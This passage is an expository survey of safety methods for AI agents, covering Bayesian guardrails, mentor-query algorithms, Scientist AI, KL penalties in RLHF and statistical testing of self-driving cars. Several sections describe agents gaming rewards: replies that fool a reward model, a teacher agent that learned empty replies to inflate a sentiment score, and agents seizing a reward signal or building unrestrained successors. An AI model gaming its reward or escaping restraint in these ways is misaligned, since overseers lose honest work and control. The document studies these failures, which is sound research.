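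They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps each. With $\alpha$ near 0, the worst-case guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few deaths and little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, it rejected few actions and deaths were frequent. Reward rose with $\alpha$ up to a point, but under the loosest limit on harm it eventually fell because many episodes ended early. The guardrail designed for independent data was about as conservative as the worst-case one with a low $\alpha$.

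The experiment did not show that the worst-case rule beats averaging. At intermediate values of $\alpha$, the two performed similarly, and the worst-case guardrail sometimes had more deaths and less reward. The limit on harm also mattered. When it was 10% per step, even a guardrail given the hidden list allowed many deaths, since a 10% risk on each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of death overall.

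The true list has a prior probability of $1/1{,}024$, so a 95% guarantee needs $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. Above about 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing. The guardrail overestimated the probability of harm much more often than the theorem requires. But when $\alpha$ was large, most of the overestimates were for safer arms, and the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of arms with a 50% chance of exploding. The good overall rate, like average calibration, therefore hid errors on the most dangerous cases.

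A real system would have many more than 1,024 hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to approximate the posterior and to search for the worst plausible hypothesis each time the agent proposes an action. They warn that an agent might learn to exploit errors in the approximation. To limit excessive caution, they suggest adding a mentor, as Cohen and Hutter did.

### Asking for help without a Bayesian prior

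*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) keeps the mentor but avoids Bayesian inference because it takes too much computation in complex environments. In the paper's model, each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances. The agent never observes these chances and learns only by asking the mentor what to do.

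Plaut and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, if an agent asks for help on a shrinking share of steps, its chance of catastrophe can approach 100% in the worst case, even with a mentor who is always safe. To prove this, they divide the possible inputs into many small sections and choose at random which action is safe in each, so asking about one section gives no information about the others.

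Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, so the agent guesses wrongly on about 450,000 steps, or 45%. The proof limits how quickly the risk can change between nearby inputs, so each wrong guess adds only about a 0.0025% chance of catastrophe on average. But after 450,000 wrong guesses, the agent's chance of having avoided catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

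The positive result needs two kinds of prior knowledge. The first is that similar inputs call for similar actions. If the mentor would choose action $\pi(x)$ for input $x$, taking that action for another input $x'$ adds at most $L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$ to the chance of catastrophe, for some constant $L$. The second is a known set of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough for an ordinary algorithm to learn when mistakes are harmless.

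The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight. At occasional random steps, it queries the mentor and lowers the weight of policies that would have chosen the wrong action. On other steps, it picks a policy at random according to the weights. Before acting, it checks for a similar earlier input for which the mentor chose the same action, and it queries the mentor if it finds none. The weights keep wrong actions rare, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one. As the number of steps $T$ grows, both the total added chance of catastrophe and the share of steps that require a query shrink to zero.

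The bounds shrink slowly when inputs have many dimensions. With $n$ dimensions, the bound on the added chance of catastrophe falls roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps, and the bound on the share of questions falls roughly as $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$. After a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, these bounds are 1% and 10% for one dimension, but 52% and 72% for ten. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, though a good summary of it might have far fewer.

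The algorithm also needs a reliable measure of similarity. Plaut and colleagues suggest using an existing detector of unfamiliar inputs, but in the retina tests described earlier, the networks' uncertainty distinguished Indian scans from American ones no better than chance. An agent with a detector that unreliable might not ask for help when it needed to.

Plaut and colleagues based the reward guarantee in their later paper, described earlier, on this kind of result. They prove that an algorithm that can avoid catastrophe in every environment covered by their assumptions also earns nearly as much reward as a mentor who acts from the start.

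### Scientist AI

Scientist AI is the most ambitious proposal of this kind. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that powerful AI is dangerous mainly when it pursues goals, and proposes a system that only explains and predicts. One part generates theories about the world and weights them by their posterior probability, with a prior that favours short descriptions. Another part answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions. Researchers could use the system to suggest hypotheses and experiments, or as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm.

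*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives a more formal safety argument for the predictor. The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so the predictor can treat human goals and falsehoods as things to explain instead of imitating them. Training also rewards the predictor only for how well it matches the posterior for a fixed dataset, not for how its answers affect the world. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from LawZero, the nonprofit developing the system, calls this second condition the core of the safety case.

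The main theorem groups possible predictors by their training loss. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even behind its guardrail, would raise the odds of a specified harm beyond an allowed amount. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, and let $C$ be the most that training can multiply that share. Then

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C\,R$$

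With $R = 10^{-9}$ and $C = 1{,}000$, the probability is at most one in a million. The short proof shows that the bound holds at each level of loss, and therefore for the average over all levels. Bengio and colleagues argue that $C$ and $R$ are small, but they do not prove it.

Bengio and colleagues' argument that $R$ is small assumes that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require 100 wrong safety judgements for each, or 10,000 in all. If each error had a 1% chance and all were independent, the chance of making every one would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. But if a single flaw in how a network represents distress could cause all 10,000 errors, the chance might be close to 1%. They say that their theorem does not assume independence and that the numbers are only illustrative.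 They suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. This search could refute the claim that $R$ is small if it found many, but it could not prove the claim.

The argument for a small $C$ is that training does not reward harm, so it does not directly favour dangerous predictors. Dangerous predictors could still become more common by accident if they share a feature that training favours for other reasons.

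The theorem also measures danger by the ideal posterior, not by what would actually happen. If nothing in the data or the prior indicates that a reply is harmful, the posterior rates it as safe and the guardrail releases it. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from missing data, from a prior engineered to cause harm, and from deliberate misuse from the scope of their argument. They write that whether the posterior reflects the relevant dangers is a separate question. The argument therefore does not address failures like that of the weather model trained without strong cyclones.

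Even the ideal posterior needs a further assumption, because the small risks from many answers could add up to a large one. The design is also incomplete, since the 2026 paper specifies what the labelling of claims and facts must achieve but gives no finished method for labelling them.

The new guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too much. The predictor approximates the average over all theories, so this guardrail doesn't use the worst-case rule either. Suppose the chance of some harm is 0.1% if the answer is withheld. A theory with a posterior probability of 1 in 10,000 predicts that releasing the answer would raise that chance to 90%, and the other theories predict no change. The average rises to only 0.109%, so a guardrail set to block answers that double the odds would release this one. The 2024 rule, with $\alpha$ at or below 0.0001, would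 block it.

### Objections to Scientist AI

A predictor without goals can still give dangerous answers. The essay *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* gives the example of asking how to cure cancer and receiving a plan that includes building an AI agent to do it. The proposed guardrail can withhold such an answer if the predictor recognises the danger. Bengio and colleagues also concede in their 2025 proposal that outside software could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and then doing it. They recommend guardrails against this too, but say technical measures must be combined with laws and international agreements.

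The same essay argues that a system cannot learn cause and effect without acting, because correlations alone fit many causal explanations. A commenter replied that some causal assumptions are easy to obtain, such as that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The author answered that this would make the system an index of human knowledge rather than a scientist. But the training data would also include results from past experiments, and people could run new ones that the system proposes. The objection is stronger for questions that need many quick rounds of trial and error.

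A network might also learn something and never report it. Researchers call the problem of extracting such knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* argues that the system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. The 2026 design tries to reduce the problem by making the system state its intermediate reasoning as claims and estimate the probability of each. Its designers accept that this is only a partial solution, because the network may hold beliefs that it cannot express in words.

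Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that making AI honest requires changing only the training objective and the way the data are processed. The podcast's host, Robert Wiblin, said critics doubt that the approach would be so technically solid in practice and worry that it will arrive too late to matter. Many customers also want agents, and Bengio believes that an extended design can provide them without losing the safety guarantees. But the July 2026 argument covers only the predictor and leaves the safety of agents built on it to future work.

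## A Bayesian imitator as a restraint on a reward-seeking agent

Developers already use a predictor to restrain a reward-seeking agent when they train chatbots. A language model starts as a base model, which only predicts text. Developers then train a copy by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards, and penalise the copy for moving too far from the base model. The penalty is meant to stop the copy from earning reward through behaviour people would never show.

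### The KL penalty as a prior

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which reply they prefer. The language model then trains for high scores from the reward model. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, training for the score alone may exploit the reward model's errors, so developers typically maximise

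$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0)=\sum_x \pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the probability that the trained model gives reply $x$, $\pi_0(x)$ is the base model's probability, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without the penalty, the best policy is to give only the highest-scoring reply, even if the reward model is perfect. With the penalty, the best policy is

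$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the likelihood. The proof is short. Solving this formula for $r$ and substituting it into the objective gives $\beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^*)$, which is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for whole sequences of an agent's steps.

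In the following example, one rare reply fools the reward model.

| Reply | Base model | Reward | Trained, $\beta=1$ | Trained, $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 70% | 1 | 81% | 19% |
| Dull | 29.9% | 0 | 13% | 1% |
| Fools the reward model | 0.1% | 5 | 6% | 80% |

An improbable reply can become common if its reward is high enough, unless its prior probability is zero. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on choosing settings such as $\beta$.

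### Why an open-minded imitator leaves room for disaster

The base model only approximates the people whose behaviour it learned to predict. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail because of this approximation error. Training the base model makes $\mathrm{KL}(\text{people}\,\Vert\,\text{base})$ small, but safety depends on $\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\Vert\,\text{people})$.

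Suppose people never take some action, but the base model gives it a 1% chance. The people's divergence from the base model is only about 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the base model takes the action 1% of the time and incurs no penalty, yet its divergence from the people is infinite. An agent that always takes the action diverges from the base model by only $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats.

A better imitator would give the action less probability in familiar situations, but a careful Bayesian imitator can't rule it out in new ones. Cohen and colleagues study an idealised imitator, $\xi$, that considers every computable way the data could have arisen and halves a hypothesis's prior probability for each extra bit in its program. Let $K$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies something.

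Their Theorem 1 concerns the moment when some event $E$ happens for the first time. Let $U$ be the utility the agent maximises, $h$ the history so far, and $v$ any expected utility below the best achievable, as $\xi$ predicts it. Then some policy $\pi$ has an expected utility above $v$ and satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\xi) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h))\ \text{bits}$$

where $d$ is a small constant. (The published statement has a slightly looser bound than this one, which comes from its proof.) The last term is there because the program that searches for the policy needs that number as its target. The bound does not depend on how the demonstrators would behave or how long the policy runs.

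The proof takes any program that predicts the demonstrators and adds an instruction to predict the high-utility policy instead once $E$ has happened. The program can find this policy by search, so the instruction adds only $\Delta$ bits, where $\Delta$ is the right-hand side of the bound. The altered program therefore has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's prior probability. No data from before $E$ can change this ratio, as in Cohen and Hutter's theorem. Since every program can be altered this way, at least a $2^{-\Delta}$ share of the posterior predicts the high-utility policy after $E$. The imitator then gives any course of action at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the policy gives it, which limits the divergence to $\Delta$ bits.

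If $\Delta$ is 100 bits, the total is about 69 nats. Over a million actions, that averages about 0.00007 nats per action, which would be very hard to notice.

More training data barely helps because the altered programs fit all of it as well as the originals do. It helps only because simple events stop being unprecedented once they have happened, so the next unprecedented event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, after a million steps, reaching step $10^9$ is still unprecedented and easy to describe, and after $10^9$ steps the same is true of step $10^{100}$. An agent could imitate the base model until such an event, using none of its allowance, and then change its behavior.

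No real system will reach step $10^{100}$, so this result overstates the practical problem. But simple new events also occur within ordinary lifetimes. Cohen and colleagues note that developers of self-driving cars keep finding unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem proves that a high-utility policy with a small divergence from the imitator exists, but it doesn't prove that training will find one. Such a policy leads to catastrophe only if near-maximal reward requires something harmful, such as seizing control of the reward signal, and the agent is capable enough to do it.

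Replacing KL divergence with another measure of distance would not necessarily help. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. A limit of 0.01 on it would let an agent take a disastrous action 1% of the time even if the base model imitated people perfectly, whereas a limit on KL divergence from the same model would forbid any action that people never take.

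### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher talking to a student, and the Mixtral base model wrote the student's replies. After each reply, a small classifier gave the agent a reward from 0 for negative sentiment to 1 for positive. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The same base model served as the prior, and the agent had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats of divergence from it per conversation, rather than a fixed penalty.

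With 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student's replies were then empty too, and the classifier scored each one as neutral, at 0.5. This increases the total reward because empty exchanges are short. If an empty exchange takes 10 tokens and an ordinary one takes 40, a conversation has room for 25 empty exchanges, which score 12.5 in total, or six ordinary ones, which score at most 6. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. With 10 nats, it moved towards empty replies but could not keep them up as reliably.

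The agent used most of its divergence budget in the first few replies. After several empty replies, the base model predicted more of them, so staying silent added little further divergence. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation without raising the budget, empty replies were about as frequent as before with a 10-nat budget and more frequent with a 20-nat budget. They therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

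A budget of 10 nats allows the agent to do in every conversation something that the base model does in one of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would stay silent after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you", so the agent was probably further from human behaviour than from the base model.

They also had GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred each side.

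| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues grant that the experiment does not directly confirm the theorem. Mixtral is not an explicitly Bayesian imitator, and both the model and the training were too weak to produce the failure the theorem describes. In the theorem, the harmful policy is simple because a short program can search for it, whereas the silence in the experiment is simple for unrelated reasons. The result was also bad rather than catastrophic. The experiment does support the claim that an agent can push a base model into simple, unhuman behaviour with little divergence. It did not vary how unfamiliar the situation was, so it provides little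 evidence about the role of unprecedented events.

### Extreme rewards and overconfident imitators

Even when the base model is a perfect imitator, the penalty can fail if the errors in the reward are sometimes enormous. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the measured reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of a reply and $X$ is the error. They prove that if $U$ has a heavy tail under the base model, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and almost no divergence from the base model.

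Suppose a policy copies the base model, except that it raises the share of replies with a reward of at least $t$ to $10/t$. This adds roughly 10 or more to the average reward. The table gives the divergence when the base model's probability of such a reply is $t^{-3}$ (a heavy tail) or $e^{-t}$ (a light tail).

| Reward $t$ | Share of replies | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
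| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the extreme rewards come from errors, the policy gains no true value. But when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the penalty can raise true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues note that real errors probably aren't independent.

The two open reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed. They also searched for replies that one of these models overrated. Giving the best reply they found 1% of the time would have increased the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible replies, so it doesn't rule out worse errors. Capping the reward removes the heavy tail, but it can create a new error, for example by teaching a stock-trading agent to ignore huge losses. Theorem 1 would still apply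 with a cap, because it already assumes a utility between 0 and 1.

Some imitators cause the opposite problem because they are too certain in unfamiliar situations. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained networks to imitate experts on simulated robot tasks, such as opening a door with a robotic hand. For each situation, the network predicted a mean and a variance for the next movement. The variance should have been large in situations far from the demonstrations, but it collapsed towards zero.

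For two bell curves with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means a distance $m$ apart, the KL divergence is $m^2/2\sigma^2$. With $m=1$, that is 0.5 nats if $\sigma=1$ but 5,000 if $\sigma=0.01$. The penalty therefore kept the agent close to the network's predictions where they were worst, which made learning slow and unstable. Replacing the network with a Gaussian process, whose variance grows away from the data, led to much better performance. But Rudner and colleagues wanted faster learning, not restraint. A large variance in unfamiliar situations also makes the penalty small for almost any movement there, which is the weakness that Cohen and colleagues describe.

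### The penalty in 2025 and 2026

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models used a KL penalty. Published training methods have since become more varied. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open system for training reasoning models, drops the penalty because these models have to move far from their starting point anyway. It also replaces the learned reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) trains a medical model with a similar method, also without the penalty. In a small test, the model still learned new knowledge within eight training steps when a weak penalty was added. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength depends on the subject, and that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none.

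Removing the penalty has drawbacks, though. In experiments reported in *APO* (2025), a model trained without it improved faster at reasoning at first, but its performance later declined, and it did worse on general benchmarks.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) recommends keeping the penalty but periodically resetting the reference model, so that the penalty does not halt progress. In Bayesian terms, each reset turns the latest posterior into the new prior and then counts the same reward again. If each round reaches its optimum, $n$ rounds give

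$$\pi_n(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,e^{n\,r(x)/\beta}$$

which is the same as a single round with the penalty divided by $n$. In the earlier example, two rounds at $\beta=1$ would raise the share of replies that fool the reward model from 0.1% to 6% and then to 80%, although each round would look moderate by itself.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base model with a more pessimistic imitator, a design from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator, chosen by the same rule as in Bengio and colleagues' guardrail. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator for help.

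Suppose two equally probable models remain. One gives actions A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and the other gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages these and gives C a probability of 0.05, so a limit of about 3 nats on the agent's KL divergence from the imitator would let the agent always choose C. The pessimistic imitator gives each action the lower of its two probabilities, which are 0.5, 0.3 and 0, and asks for help the remaining 20% of the time. Because it gives C a probability of 0, no finite limit would let the agent choose C.

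If the set contains the true demonstrator, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would, so a limit on the agent's divergence from the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on its divergence from the demonstrator. Unlike the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues, this method doesn't need a measure of how similar two situations are, but its prior must include the true demonstrator.

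The 2021 paper tested the imitator without a reward-seeking agent on a toy problem. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with 531,441 possible models of the travel agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. The formal guarantee is far weaker. It bounds the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking for help at about $2\times10^{50}$ for this problem.

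Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator well for a large language model. For every action, it would have to find the lowest probability that any plausible model of human behaviour assigns. An ensemble of networks might replace the full set of plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility. As with the guardrail, engineers would also have to guess the prior probability of the true model. Even a perfect version would need people available to help, and it could prevent an agent from using good strategies that no person would try.

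*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes using the imitator's weakness, its openness to strange hypotheses, to make an agent cautious. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows a very negative reward, $-L$. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything new and a lot to lose. It hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its expected reward falls to −1 or below. If it gives probability $p$ to receiving $-L$ forever, its expected reward is at most $1-(L+1)p$, so with $L$ at one million, a probability of about two in a million is enough to make it hand over control.

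Ebtekar and Cohen prove that for some constant $C$, if $L$ is at least $2^{K(E)+C}$, the agent never causes $E$ before a mentor has. For an event that takes 100 bits to describe, this guarantee requires $L$ to be at least about $10^{30}$ times $2^C$. Like the pessimistic imitator, this agent can't be computed exactly, and they have not tested an approximation. It would also avoid beneficial new events, as Cohen and Hutter's agent would. And it might build a successor without the same restraint, and a mentor who later took control might be unable to stop that successor.

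## What a prior adds to failure-free testing

The guarantees for pessimistic agents and imitators are theorems about idealised systems, so engineers still have to check whether prior knowledge has made catastrophes rare in a real system. They can run the system and count the catastrophes, but for very rare failures this takes so long that they may need more prior knowledge to finish the check.

### The length of a test without a prior

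Suppose a type of self-driving car is involved in deaths at a constant rate of $r$ per mile. The chance of no deaths in $n$ miles is about $e^{-rn}$. To rule out the rate $r$ with 95% confidence, the test must be so long that a car this dangerous would get through it without a death only 5% of the time:

$$e^{-rn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied this to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got a requirement of 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the same test for them takes only 3.9 million miles, or two months.

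These figures are minimums because they assume no failures during the test. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would fail the 275-million-mile test 95% of the time, and even a car ten times as safe would fail it about a quarter of the time. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage for a car that has fatal crashes but is 20% safer than human drivers. It would have to drive 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference.

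The 95% confidence level means that an unsafe car would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is easily mistaken for the probability that the car is safe, which can't be calculated without a prior.

### How much a prior saves

Suppose the target is the human death rate, and an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that the car's rate is a tenth of the target and a 10% chance that it is ten times the target. A car with the higher rate has only a 3.8% chance of driving 30 million miles without a death, so after 30 million death-free miles, the probability of the higher rate falls from 10% to 0.4%. The assessor is then 99.6% sure that the car meets the target, after about a ninth of the mileage that Kalra and Paddock require for 95% confidence.

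This works because the assessor ruled out everything between very safe and very dangerous. Suppose the assessor instead puts half of the 10% on a rate just above the target.

| Death rate, relative to the target | First prior | After 30 million miles | Second prior | After 30 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 99.6% | 90% | 95.9% |
| 1.1 | – | – | 5% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.4% | 5% | 0.2% |

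The chance that the car misses the target is now about 4%. A car slightly worse than the target has a 70% chance of driving 30 million miles without a death, so a clean record over that distance is weak evidence against the car being slightly worse. Reducing the chance to 0.4% again would take about 233 million miles without a death, which eliminates most of the saving in test miles.

The *expected* death rate after 30 million miles is almost the same under both priors, at 14% of the target under the first and 16% under the second. So an assessor who wants to limit deaths might not care much about a small chance of narrowly missing the target, but a regulator with a legal limit might.

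### The worst prior that fits the evidence

Few assessors could defend either of these priors in detail. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a method called conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% sure that the death rate is below $\epsilon$". Many priors fit such a statement, and the method reports the least favourable answer that any of them gives.

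Let $\theta$ be the assessor's belief that the rate is at most $\epsilon$, the developers' engineering goal, and let $p$ be the higher rate that the test has to rule out. If no deaths occur, the worst prior puts all of $\theta$ exactly at $\epsilon$ and all the rest just above $p$, where a clean record does least to count against it. The probability that the car meets the target is then at least

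$$\frac{\theta\,e^{-\epsilon n}}{\theta\,e^{-\epsilon n} + (1-\theta)\,e^{-pn}}$$

Zhao and colleagues set $p$ at the human death rate and $\epsilon$ at a hundredth of it. The table gives the death-free miles needed to be 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. They calculated the values for 10% and 90%, and the other two follow from the formula.

| Prior belief that the goal has been met | Death-free miles needed |
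|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

A strong prior belief cuts the test to a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, while a weak one makes it longer. In the last row, an assessor who is already 95% sure doesn't need to test at all, so the conclusion depends entirely on where that belief comes from.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on the record of similar systems that passed similar checks. This is difficult for a new technology. Road testing would take about 27 billion death-free miles to confirm that even one earlier system had met the goal of 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles. They also suggest relying on simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. That seems more promising, but a verified braking system does not help if nothing triggers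 it.

For a stricter target of 4.12 deaths per billion miles and the same 90% belief, a single death raises the requirement to 3.88 billion miles, about 20 times what the formula gives with no deaths. The increase is so large because the worst prior now puts the 90% on a car so close to perfect that a death would be almost impossible. A death is therefore strong evidence against that car. An assessor who could rule out near-perfect cars would need fewer miles.

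New software raises a similar problem. Suppose the old version has driven the required 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, all those miles count for it too. If the assessor is only 99% sure of this, the new version needs about 19 million death-free miles of its own. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed. Zhao and colleagues apply the same calculation to a car that moves to a new city.

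They also warn against reusing a worst-case prior for a different question. In the 30-million-mile example, if the question is whether the car meets the target, the worst place for the remaining 10% is just above the target. If the question is the expected death rate, the worst place is about three times the target, where the car is dangerous but still has a fair chance of a clean record. An assessor who uses the first prior to answer the second question will be too optimistic.

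### The warnings of 1993

The problem is older than self-driving cars. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the common requirement that critical systems in airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because a system that only just met it would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

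Littlewood and Strigini argued that nobody could demonstrate such reliability for complex software. Fixing faults as they appear gives diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In test data from one command and control system, increasing the average time between failures 3.7-fold took almost 12 times as much testing. A fix can also introduce a new fault worse than the old one, so a safety-critical program needs a long failure-free run after its last fix.

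Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Running several separately written programs and taking a vote would help if the programs failed independently, but Butler and Finelli point out that no feasible experiment could confirm independence at such low failure rates. Ensembles of neural networks have the same problem when they share training data.

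Conservative Bayesian inference does not remove this obstacle. With a 90% prior belief that the system meets a goal 100 times stricter than the target, it cuts the required failure-free testing to about a quarter, whatever the target is. For a target of one failure per billion hours, a single copy would still have to run without failure for about 750 million hours, or 86,000 years. Strigini and his colleagues accept in the 2020 paper that some targets will remain too strict to verify.

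### Evidence from design, near misses and simulation

One reply is to build systems that engineers can prove things about. *Design for Validation* recommends designs whose reliability does not depend directly on quantities that nobody can measure accurately. In *Design Strategy for a Formally Verified Reliable Computing Platform*, Butler, Caldwell and Di Vito (1991) applied this idea to a real-time control computer. They allowed only techniques they could describe completely in mathematics, and rejected more powerful ones that engineers can assess only by simulation and testing.

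A neural network that recognises pedestrians is of the second kind. Proof can still justify a strong prior belief about the parts around the network, such as a speed limit or the code that checks an agent's tool calls. But a proof shows only that a system meets its written specification, and nobody has a mathematical specification of what a pedestrian looks like.

Another reply is to count precursors, which are less serious but more frequent events, such as near misses or minor injuries. Kalra and Paddock used US figures that show about 71 reported injuries for every death. If the same ratio held for self-driving cars, a few million miles of injury data would be enough to estimate the death rate. That ratio is itself prior knowledge, and it may be wrong for a machine that makes different mistakes from people. Developers also record disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the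 software. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in disengagements useful for planning but not for safety claims. Engineers could remove most of the common causes of disengagements without fixing a rare fault that causes deaths.

Simulation is much faster than driving. By 2020, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven about 20 million on public roads. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that thorough testing of a complete system may be feasible where engineers can automate the tests or have good reason to trust a realistic simulator. It suggests this is less likely to be feasible for road vehicles, because they interact with such varied surroundings.

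How far one trusts the simulator limits the value of simulated miles. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the car is unsafe and, if it is, a 20% chance that the simulator would never reproduce the dangerous situation. Even a perfect record over unlimited simulated miles would then lower the probability that the car is unsafe only to $0.02/0.92$, or 2.2%. A simulator whose pedestrians cross only at crosswalks, for example, would never have revealed the fault behind the Tempe crash.

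### What robotaxi mileage can establish

Waymo's robotaxis now provide the largest public test of this kind. Waymo reports that its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crash rates, regardless of fault, with those of average human drivers in the same areas. The table gives crashes per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
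|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. The figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, when human drivers would have had about 58. A 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs up to about nine, still less than a sixth of 58. This conclusion requires no prior belief about the software, but the comparison depends on Waymo's adjustments for the streets its cars use and for injury crashes that human drivers never report.

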